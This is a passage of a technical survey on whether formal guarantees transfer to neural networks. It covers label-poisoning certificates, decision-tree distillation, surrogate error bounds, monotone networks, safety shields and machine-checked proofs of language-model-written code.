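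Their certificate covers altered input features, and it is sound but incomplete because they have to bound the kernel's entries. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) give an exact certificate for altered labels, which is possible because flipping a label leaves the kernel unchanged. They tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network.

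On a two-class citation dataset with 20 labelled papers, the best graph network had a certified accuracy of 79% against an attacker who flips one label, compared with 23% for an ordinary network that ignores the links between papers. With four flips, no individual prediction was certifiably safe. But an attacker who wants to change many predictions has to use the same set of flips for all of them. Whichever four labels the attacker picks, more than 40% of the predictions made by each graph network tested stay the same.

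The program has three yes-or-no variables per labelled example, so it can handle at most a few hundred examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this limit by making the SVM's penalty on large weights so strong that every training example counts equally. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of the sum of each training example's label times its similarity to the test input.

Suppose these contributions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 1.3. Flipping the first label subtracts 1.0 and leaves 0.3, and also flipping the second makes the sum negative. Flipping the largest contributions first is the best attack, so the prediction is safe against any one flip but not every pair of flips.

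On CIFAR-10, this method certified some test images against as many as 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. But the certified model is far from a typical deep network. Its inputs are features from SimCLR, a separate network trained without labels. The model itself is infinitely wide but has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of those features.

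The exact certificates also show that splitting the training data among more networks can weaken the guarantee. A vote among ten infinitely wide networks, trained with squared loss, withstood 219 flipped labels for half of the images it classified correctly, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000 networks. Ordinary vote counting treats one flipped label as enough to change a network's vote, but a network trained on a larger part of the data can withstand more than one.

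### Do real networks behave like their kernel?

Both groups cite a result that, with high probability, the output of a network of finite width w differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. At a width of 1,000, ln(w)/√w is 0.22, and at a million it is 0.014, but without the value of the constant, we can't use these numbers to bound the difference for any particular network.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, with explicit constants, that a wide network with one hidden layer fits its training data exponentially fast. The theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 training examples and at least 10¹⁶ for 32. This number grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of examples, because the proof has to ensure that the neural tangent kernel barely changes during training. Zhu calls the result's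 practical reach narrow.

These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary, so experiments matter too. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested a condition that holds when a network is nearly linear in its weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer did not meet this condition on 16 data points, even with ten million hidden units. A standard image network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude, and adding data widened the gap.

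Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, compared the prediction errors of networks and their neural tangent kernels (NTKs). Adding a layer changed the network's error differently from the kernel's. A kernel that leaves out training had almost the same error as the NTK, which casts doubt on whether the NTK captures what training does. A poisoning certificate for the kernel therefore does not certify a network of ordinary size.

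### Drift towards large margins

Another link to SVMs doesn't require a very wide network. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the classifier's weight vector towards the maximum-margin solution, even without a penalty on large weights. Once every example is classified correctly, an example with score s has a loss of about e^(−s). An example with a score of 10 then changes the weights about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so training mostly improves the smallest margins.

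Lyu and Li extended this in 2019 to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Once training has separated the data, the direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for maximizing the margin.

For an SVM, a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximum margin is the best solution. For a network, the problem is non-convex, so such a point may not be even a local maximum of the margin. The guarantee that training converges to such a point also holds only in the limit of infinite training. In the linear case, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total. A large margin alone does not give a deep network a certified radius or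 a useful error bound.

The KKT conditions can still support a guarantee when the data are simple enough. At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples, much as an SVM's weights are a sum over support vectors. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses this structure to delete an example by subtracting its contribution, which leaves the weights unchanged if the example contributed nothing.

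The proof requires training inputs that are almost perpendicular to one another. For m examples and n hidden units, one of its lemmas requires the dot products between inputs to be at most 1/(4mn). With 1,000 examples and 100 units, that limit is 0.0000025. Random inputs of length 1 would typically need more than 100 billion features to have dot products that small.

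## Does a proof about a distilled tree or surrogate cover the network it copies?

A proof about a distilled model covers the original network only if someone also proves that the two always give the same output. Researchers can do this for small networks with few inputs. For other networks, they can deploy the distilled model instead, so that the proof applies to the system in use, or they can treat the distilled model as evidence about the network. Such evidence can bound the network's average error, but it can't establish a worst-case property, such as robustness at a given input.

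### Deploying the tree instead

A single decision tree is an attractive replacement for a network because a program can verify its robustness in linear time. But trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards which action to take in each state of a game or machine. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train a network first, then copy it into a tree with an algorithm called VIPER.

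Simply fitting a tree to a record of the network's decisions can work badly, because mistakes compound. After one wrong action, the tree may reach a state that the network never visited, so it has no example to follow. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on the resulting loss. Suppose the loss at each step is at most 1, and the tree's action differs from the network's in a share ε of the states that the network visits. Over T steps, the tree's total loss can exceed the network's by up to T²ε, because there are about Tε mistakes and each can spoil up to T steps. With 200 steps and ε = 0.1%, the tree's total loss can be up to 40 higher.

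VIPER reduces this problem as follows:

1. Let the current model play, and record the states it visits. In the first round the current model is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the training data.
3. Give each state a weight, which is the network's expected future reward from that state minus its expected reward after the worst available action.
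4. Draw a sample of the data in proportion to these weights, and fit a tree to it.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 1 gives the tree examples from the states that its own mistakes lead to. Step 3 gives more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. In the video game Pong, for example, a paddle with plenty of time to reach the ball can move either way, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Without the weights, the smallest tree with a perfect score on Atari Pong had 7,967 nodes, while VIPER needed 769.

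Bastani and colleagues had no formula for how the Atari game responds to each action, so they could verify only the robustness of that tree. Verification took under three seconds for each of five states. The verifier Reluplex, run on a network with the same inputs, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Current network verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

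More can be proved about a toy version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this version perfectly in tests. The proof that the tree never loses is by induction. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the game goes on forever. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so a general-purpose logic solver can check that the ball always returns in time by checking a set of linear inequalities.

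The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a node that chose a safer action in that situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. They then proved that the repaired system never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed is at least one unit per step. Each check took under five seconds.

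The original network did not fail on the tree's counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues note that they can't tell whether it fails on others. The proof about the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network.

A tree can also copy a network's faults. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, a network and the tree copied from it both got perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning that the system did not settle at its target position. To prove that a tree was stable, Bastani and colleagues had to copy it from a different controller that was designed to be stable. That proof covers only states within 0.03 of the target in every variable.

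### What a small tree can copy

The Pong proofs depend on symbolic inputs. The Atari network takes pixels as input, but the tree takes seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. Other software has to extract those numbers from the screen, and the proof assumes it does so correctly. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs about a machine's behaviour need a model of its motion in terms of such numbers anyway. But if a vision network supplies the numbers, the proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

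Trees also become large when the network's decision boundary slopes. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time, so it must approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on a square grid where the correct move is left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. A model that could split along a sloping line needed 3 nodes at every size.

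Harder control tasks need much larger trees. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Distillation can preserve most of a network's accuracy on images when the student is another network. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026), a student 21.6 times smaller than its teacher was 2.76 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100. But verifying that student still requires a network verifier. Bastani and colleagues' trees take a few chosen quantities as input, so their results don't show how much accuracy a tree would lose on photographs or text.

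### Converting a network into an identical tree

Every ReLU network that picks the class with the highest score has an exactly equivalent tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. The network has one hidden unit, which outputs relu(x), where x is one of the inputs. Its scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.001, 0 and relu(x). The tree first tests whether x is above 0. If it isn't, the tree picks class 1. If it is, the tree tests whether x is above 0.001, and picks class 3 if so and class 1 otherwise.

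The general method starts with the whole input space and finds a hidden unit that is on for some inputs and off for others. It splits the space where that unit switches, then repeats this on each part. Once every unit is either always on or always off within a region, the scores there are linear functions of the input. The method then splits the region further until one class has the highest score throughout each part, which becomes a leaf. Linear programs check whether any input can reach each proposed branch, so the tree contains no unreachable branches.

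The tree and the network compute the same function, so a proof about the tree also covers the network, apart from rounding errors. Engineers can verify the tree and keep running the network.

Verification remains difficult because the tree can be very large. Each comparison uses a weighted sum of the inputs, so the leaves are general polytopes rather than boxes. A verifier can still find the distance from an input to every leaf by solving one linear program per leaf, which takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method can convert every network into such a tree in polynomial time.

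Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of nodes in the tree. The limit is polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. For two hidden layers of 32 units, the main factor in the limit is about 260,000 with two inputs and 1.9 billion with four. Real trees can be much smaller, and the program took under a minute to convert each controller they tested.

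Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for a two-input controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill, and up to twice as fast for a four-input controller that balances a pole. Both results came from a method that checks one or two time steps at once and overestimates the set of states the system can reach. Checking a whole run at once was far harder. Even for a car controller with a single hidden unit, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds on runs longer than 38 steps with the network, or 64 steps with the tree.

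Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, but acknowledge that it may still scale poorly on images. They use the trees mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to the network's output, because splits that combine many features are hard for people to read.

### Trees as evidence about drone controllers

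*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses decision trees that approximate neural networks as evidence about those networks. The networks control simulated drones that move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. The main experiments use five drones.

For each drone, they fitted a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes to 100,000 of the network's decisions. On 20,000 other decisions, the trees picked the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. These trees used features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. When the trees used the raw observations instead, agreement fell to 78.2%.

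Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into input for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, but failed the two on capturing all the targets and dividing up roles. To check whether the results hold for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and reported results for six of the requirements.

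| Property | Required | Calculated for the trees | Simulated with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Targets captured by coordination | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
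| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six properties, and the three safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The table leaves out the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and loss of contact between drones.

The figures are not strict upper or lower limits, even for the trees. PRISM can't handle all the drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal analyse two at a time and represent the others by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They also assume that each tree sometimes takes a random action, at a rate estimated from data. They explicitly do not claim provably conservative bounds.

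Farooq and Iqbal's estimate of the possible error is too large to support their safety claim. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for each pair of drones, and seven drones form 21 pairs. They allow an error of 0.08 points per pair, which adds up to 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. This error alone exceeds 1%, although they write that it leaves the total "well below the 1% safety threshold". Adding the calculated collision probability of 0.41% for seven drones gives 2.09%. For five drones, which form ten pairs, the calculated probability of 0.3% plus an error of 0.8 points gives 1.1%, which is also above the threshold.

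Halving the data used to model the other drones changed the calculated collision probability by 0.08, but that figure isn't a proven limit on the error either. The true error may be much smaller than 1.68 points, but this calculation can't show that the collision probability is below 1%.

Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability with a range that very likely contains the true value. They expect this to raise the calculated limit for collisions to about 0.8%. The ranges would account for uncertainty in the estimated behaviour of the other drones, but not for the differences between the trees and the networks.

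The simulations are better evidence about the networks. If 20 of 10,000 episodes ended in a collision, the test-set bound puts the networks' collision rate at no more than about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for the same simulator and the same distribution of starting positions. This calculation doesn't use the trees. An auditor can still use them for inspection, by extracting the branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

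### Why high fidelity is not enough

Fidelity is an average over sampled inputs, but a worst-case property must hold for every input. Suppose a tree brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away, and a network does the same except that it accelerates between 4.000 and 4.001 metres. If all distances up to 100 metres are equally common, the two models disagree on 0.001% of inputs, and a test on 20,000 random distances has an 82% chance of finding no disagreement. We can prove that the tree brakes for every obstacle closer than 10 metres, but the same claim is false for the network.

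More random samples lower the upper bound on how often the surrogate and the network disagree, but never to zero, and attackers look for the inputs that random sampling misses.

When a model makes many decisions in a row, even an average over whole episodes carries over poorly. Start the tree and the network in the same state and expose them to the same random events. They behave identically until they first disagree. The chance of an accident can therefore differ between them by at most the chance that they disagree at some point in the episode, which is at most the number of steps H times the disagreement rate ε. Farooq and Iqbal state this result as

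accident probability of the network ≤ accident probability of the tree + H·ε.

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, H·ε is 4.2, so the bound on the collision probability exceeds 1 and is vacuous, as the paper acknowledges. For a tree with a collision probability of 0.3%, proving this way that the network's is at most 1% would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.0035%, or one decision in about 29,000.

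The effect of disagreements depends on where they occur. In the drone study, only 7% happened when another drone was within two cells, while 68% happened when a drone had at least three others in communication range. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that this is why the safety figures matched more closely than the figures for capturing targets. Their explanation is plausible, but it also rests on sampled episodes.

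Fidelity can also be much lower than 97.9%. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that a 199-node tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest with about 190,000 nodes matched the network in only 63.3%, so a larger copy isn't always more faithful. The paper suggests that the forest averaged over inconsistent training labels, which came from sampling the network's random choices three times per state.

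A worst-case proof about the tree would also hold for the network if a solver showed that the two agree on every relevant input. Vasic and colleagues point out that logic solvers can find inputs on which two tree-based models differ, or prove that there are none. But to compare a tree with a network, the solver has to reason about the whole network, so one could just use it to verify the property on the network directly.

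### What carries over: average error

A limit on the surrogate's average error does give a limit for the network. Whenever the network is wrong about an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two models disagree. So

network's error ≤ surrogate's error + disagreement rate.

If a surrogate is wrong on 5% of new inputs and disagrees with the network on 3% of them, the network is wrong on at least 2% and at most 8%.

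Disagreement can be measured on unlabeled inputs, because it only requires running both models and comparing their outputs. If the models disagree on 300 of 10,000 fresh inputs, the test-set bound limits the true disagreement rate to about 3.3% at 95% confidence. If the 5% limit on the surrogate's error also holds at 95% confidence, the network's error is at most 8.3% with at least 90% confidence, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of failing.

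Bazinet and colleagues use this argument to certify ordinary networks without changing them. Their surrogates are also neural networks, but each has its own guarantee. The table lists the resulting limits on the original networks' error, which hold with 99% confidence, for a small network on MNIST and for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the surrogate's guarantee | MNIST network | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
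|---|---|---|
| Training on a random part of the data and testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compression into a short description | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Two earlier types of bound that apply to the unmodified ResNet18 were too loose to be useful. One limited the network's error to 90.58%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes, and the other, a norm-based bound, was above 10²¹%.

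A weak surrogate loosens the limit on the network's error both by making more errors itself and by disagreeing more often with the network. The compressed surrogate for ResNet18 had a test error of 14.95%. ResNet18 is wrong on only 5.84% of test images, so the two must disagree on at least 9.11% of them. The limit adds the surrogate's error to this disagreement, so it could not fall below about 24% even with unlimited data. This would be a serious problem for trees on any task where they are much less accurate than the network.

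The best result in the table comes from a plain held-out test of a second network. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images to test ResNet18 itself, an error rate equal to the measured 5.84% would have given a test-set bound of about 6.5%. So the disagreement method is useful mainly when labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. It doesn't need many unlabelled inputs, since the MNIST bounds hardly improved beyond one or two thousand.

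They also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, which they had trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Each surrogate was the same kind of model with a trained update of about two kilobytes. It learned partly by copying the original's answers on unlabelled reviews, which reduces disagreement between the two. But they measured disagreement on the same reviews, so the bound has to cover every surrogate that training could have produced, and the length of the update counts twice.

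The main results for these models are limits on the Huber loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer and is at most 0.18 in this setting. The limit was 0.059 for DistilBERT, which had a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT2, which had a test loss of 0.010. The GPT2 limit is 84% of the maximum, so it guarantees little. The limits on both models' error rates were below 50%, the error rate of guessing on this task.

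A bound on disagreement can also limit how much error a replacement adds when neither model has a useful error bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues rounded each weight of DistilBERT and GPT2 to four bits. For the best four-bit copy of each model, they bounded disagreement with the original at about 2%, so switching to that copy raises the error rate on similar reviews by at most about two percentage points.

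## Can a network combined with a simpler component be given a guarantee?

Adding a simpler component to a network can restore a guarantee, but only for the part of the system that the proof covers. A linear classifier on a network's features regains the error bound for linear classifiers, but rarely a useful certified radius. A network with only non-negative weights is monotone over its whole input space. A shield can keep a machine safe regardless of what its network outputs, if the model of the machine is accurate. A proof checker can certify a network's output without any assumption about the network, but this only shows that the output meets the specification, which may itself be wrong.

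### Simple classifiers on network features

The last layer of a deep classifier is already a linear model. The earlier layers, called the encoder, turn an input x into a list of numerical features φ(x), and the last layer computes w·φ(x) + b. Developers often freeze the encoder of a large pretrained network and train a new linear classifier, SVM or tree ensemble on its features.

If the encoder was trained on separate data, it is a fixed function, like the feature map of a kernel. The theorems about halfspaces then apply to the features, whatever the encoder's size. An SVM trained on the features has the same margin and support-vector bounds as any other SVM.

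These bounds fail if the encoder was trained on the same examples. A network that has memorized random labels, like those Zhang and colleagues trained, separates the training images perfectly at its last layer, and can do so with a wide margin, because the earlier layers have arranged the images to suit their labels. A margin bound applied to the last layer alone could therefore be low for a network that is wrong on 90% of new images. A valid bound has to allow for every encoder that training could have produced, which leads back to the vacuous bounds for whole networks. Training the encoder on the same images without their labels also breaks the proof, because the features are not independent of the sample.

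Guarantees about training also apply only to the simpler component. When the encoder is frozen, training the linear classifier is a convex problem, so it is possible to prove that a solution is close to the best one. Adding a little noise can also make the trained classifier differentially private, which protects the records used to train the classifier but not those used to train the encoder.

The simple classifier helps much less with robustness. The linear formula gives the exact distance from φ(x) to the boundary, but an attacker changes x. Dividing that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius in the input space. With a feature distance of 1 and a constant of 50, the radius is 0.02. This Euclidean radius allows a change of five brightness levels in one colour value of one pixel, or less than a tenth of a level in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. Encoders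 built from 1-Lipschitz layers keep the constant at or below 1, but they are less accurate.

Putting a decision tree on top of the encoder doesn't help either. The tree's leaves are boxes in feature space, but the inputs the encoder maps to one box can form a complicated collection of polytopes. A verifier can combine the encoder and the tree in one mixed-integer program, but it must still handle all of the encoder's undecided units, which is the difficult part of verifying the original network.

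The safeNLP benchmark has a similar design, with a small network classifying a language model's sentence vectors. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen the inputs of larger language systems. Such a filter could still misjudge a question whose vector falls outside every verified box.

### Monotone networks

Another option is to build the required property, such as monotonicity, into the network's architecture. A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with all others unchanged, never lowers the output. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. Monotonicity also rules out the glitches, or brief reversals, that Chandra and colleagues found in tree ensembles.

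Boosting libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM can constrain a model to be monotone in a chosen feature. Whenever a tree splits on that feature, the training program sets a limit on the leaf values. Values on the low side must stay at or below the limit, and values on the high side must stay at or above it. Raising the feature therefore never moves an input to a leaf with a lower value. A sum of monotone trees is also monotone, so the guarantee covers the whole ensemble.

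A network is monotone in all its inputs if its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof for networks with one input, and the same argument works for several. Suppose each feature of input A is no greater than the corresponding feature of input B. Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding the same constants to both preserves this order, and so does the activation function, so the value of each first-layer unit is no greater for A than for B. The same argument applies to each later layer, including the output.

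This guarantee covers every pair of inputs for a network of any depth and width, and it requires no verifier. Archer and Wang used such networks in 1993, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026).

Requiring non-negative weights can make a network much less flexible. With ReLU units, the network can then only produce a convex function, whose slope can increase but never decrease. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) warns that such a network may approximate a non-convex function arbitrarily badly.

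For example, suppose the target rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until x = 2. A convex function's value at 1 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2. If a convex network is within e of the target at all three points, then 1 − e ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2, so e is at least 0.25 however many units the network has. Monotone boosted trees don't have this problem, because they can approximate the curve with many small steps.

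An ordinary ReLU network fits this target exactly as relu(x) − relu(x − 1), but that formula contains a negative weight. There are several ways to fit such functions and stay monotone:

- Use an activation function that levels off, such as the sigmoid. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that badly chosen starting weights can then make the gradients vanish, which stalls training.
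- Combine ReLU with its mirror image, −relu(−z), which also never decreases but is flat at the top instead of the bottom. In the example, 1 − relu(1 − x) fits the target exactly.
- Take minima and maxima of linear functions with non-negative weights, as Sill did in 1997. The target is the smaller of x and 1.

Often the output should be monotone in only some features. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that restricts the signs of first-layer weights only for those features and keeps the weights in all later layers non-negative.

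*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead checks monotonicity after training. A differentiable function is monotone in a feature exactly when its derivative with respect to that feature is never negative. In a ReLU network, the derivative stays the same as long as the pattern of on and off units does, so a mixed-integer program can search the whole input space for the lowest derivative. For relu(x) − relu(x − 1) between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 until x = 1 and 0 after that, so the function passes the check despite its negative weight. Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case.

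Neither approach ensures that the network is accurate, since a function that gives everyone the same score is also monotone. The guarantee applies only when comparing applicants whose unconstrained features are identical. An applicant with a higher income but larger debts may still get a lower score.

### Shields and fallback controllers

When a network controls a machine, a simple program called a shield can check each action before it takes effect. The shield works out whether the machine could still reach safety after the action. If not, the shield hands control to a verified fallback controller.

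Suppose a car's brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, and a network chooses the acceleration ten times a second. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The network proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second every second:

- With a wall 43 metres ahead, the car would be 40.99 metres from it a tenth of a second later. It would need 40.80 metres to stop, so the shield allows the action.
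- With the wall 42 metres ahead, only 39.99 metres would remain, so the shield brakes.

The safety proof is by induction. If the car can stop in time now, it can still stop in time after any action the shield allows, and after braking. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the car and a correct distance measurement. For example, on a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts braking 43 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7.5 metres per second.

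A designer can allow for these errors by assuming a longer stopping distance, but the shield will then override the network more often. The design also needs a fallback that can operate safely starting from any state the shield permits. A car's fallback can usually be to stop, but an aeroplane's must keep it flying. A distilled tree like the repaired Pong player could serve as a fallback if someone has verified it for the real machine.

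### Learned certificates for control

For a braking car, a formula describes the states from which it can stop. Most machines have no such formula, so researchers train a network to find a substitute. A safety certificate is a function h of the machine's state that meets two conditions:

1. Every state where h is at least 0 is safe.
2. If h is at least 0 now, it will be at least 0 after the next step.

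A machine that starts with h at or above 0 then stays safe forever. In the car example, h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A stability certificate, or Lyapunov function, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step, much as friction drains energy from a ball rolling in a bowl.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the training method, because a verifier checks the conditions after training. Polynomials are a common alternative to networks, but *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that they scale poorly. A degree-4 polynomial has 210 coefficients with six state variables and 10,626 with twenty.

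*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks as certificates. Its network takes the minimum of several branches, and the paper proves that this design can approximate monotone functions. A monotone function reaches its lowest and highest values over a box at two opposite corners, so running the network on those two corners gives its exact range without splitting the box.

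Checking a general certificate is harder than checking local robustness because the conditions must hold across the whole state space, not just near one input. The competition's cersyve benchmark draws on nine common control tasks with two to six state variables, and its networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Each cersyve network includes the certificate, the controller and a model of how the machine moves. The model is needed because the second condition concerns the next state, which depends on how the machine responds to the controller.

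An inaccurate model weakens the guarantee. Suppose a number x measures how far a machine is from its target, and the model predicts that x shrinks by a fifth at every step, so the size of x is a stability certificate. If the real machine can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 per step, we can prove only that x settles between about −0.5 and 0.5. If safety requires x to stay between −1 and 1, errors of up to 0.2 per step are harmless, but an error of 0.3 could take x from 1 to 1.1.

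The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses a learned model, a small ReLU network that approximates the motion of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in two dimensions. The complete network has six inputs and 275 parameters. A stability proof applies to the learned model, and extending it to the real drone would require a proven bound on the difference between the two.

Cameras add another difficulty because the model must also predict the images they will produce. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generative network replaces the camera and produces each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generative network can produce.

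### Checking the output instead of the network

The guarantee can also apply to what a network produces. When a language model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a checker tests every step. A proof with an invalid step fails, whatever the model's size, training or robustness. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects the bad proof and the model has to try again. Similarly, an SVM's duality gap shows how good a solution is without requiring trust in the solver.

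The same method works for software if someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A model then writes a proof that the program meets it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that this kind of formal verification has historically taken experts years. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

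The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 such programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, too many to test individually.

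The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't establish that the libraries produce correct results, because a program that exits normally with the wrong answer also meets the specification.

Other projects have proved more specific properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

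### When the specification is wrong

A proof checker can't verify that a specification expresses what people want. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a language model could prove this. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If one model writes both the specification and the program, the same mistake can appear in both, and the proof will still pass.

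This risk is smallest for well-known theorems. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The statement is short and others had written it independently, so a reader can know what the proof establishes without following it.

Most software has no such reference. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people had to compare each definition and theorem statement by hand with the paper being formalized. They spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until they were readable, and writing the definitions and statements was harder than writing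 the proofs.

Errors can also occur in components that the proof assumes are correct. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal dependencies. Gunton reviews the verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong properties for those parts, but people later found gaps beyond its known limitations.

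Users need to know which code the proofs cover, which specification that code meets and what the proofs assume, and better documentation would at least tell them. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes revising the documentation of the verification company Cryspen's own libraries to state their guarantees more precisely.
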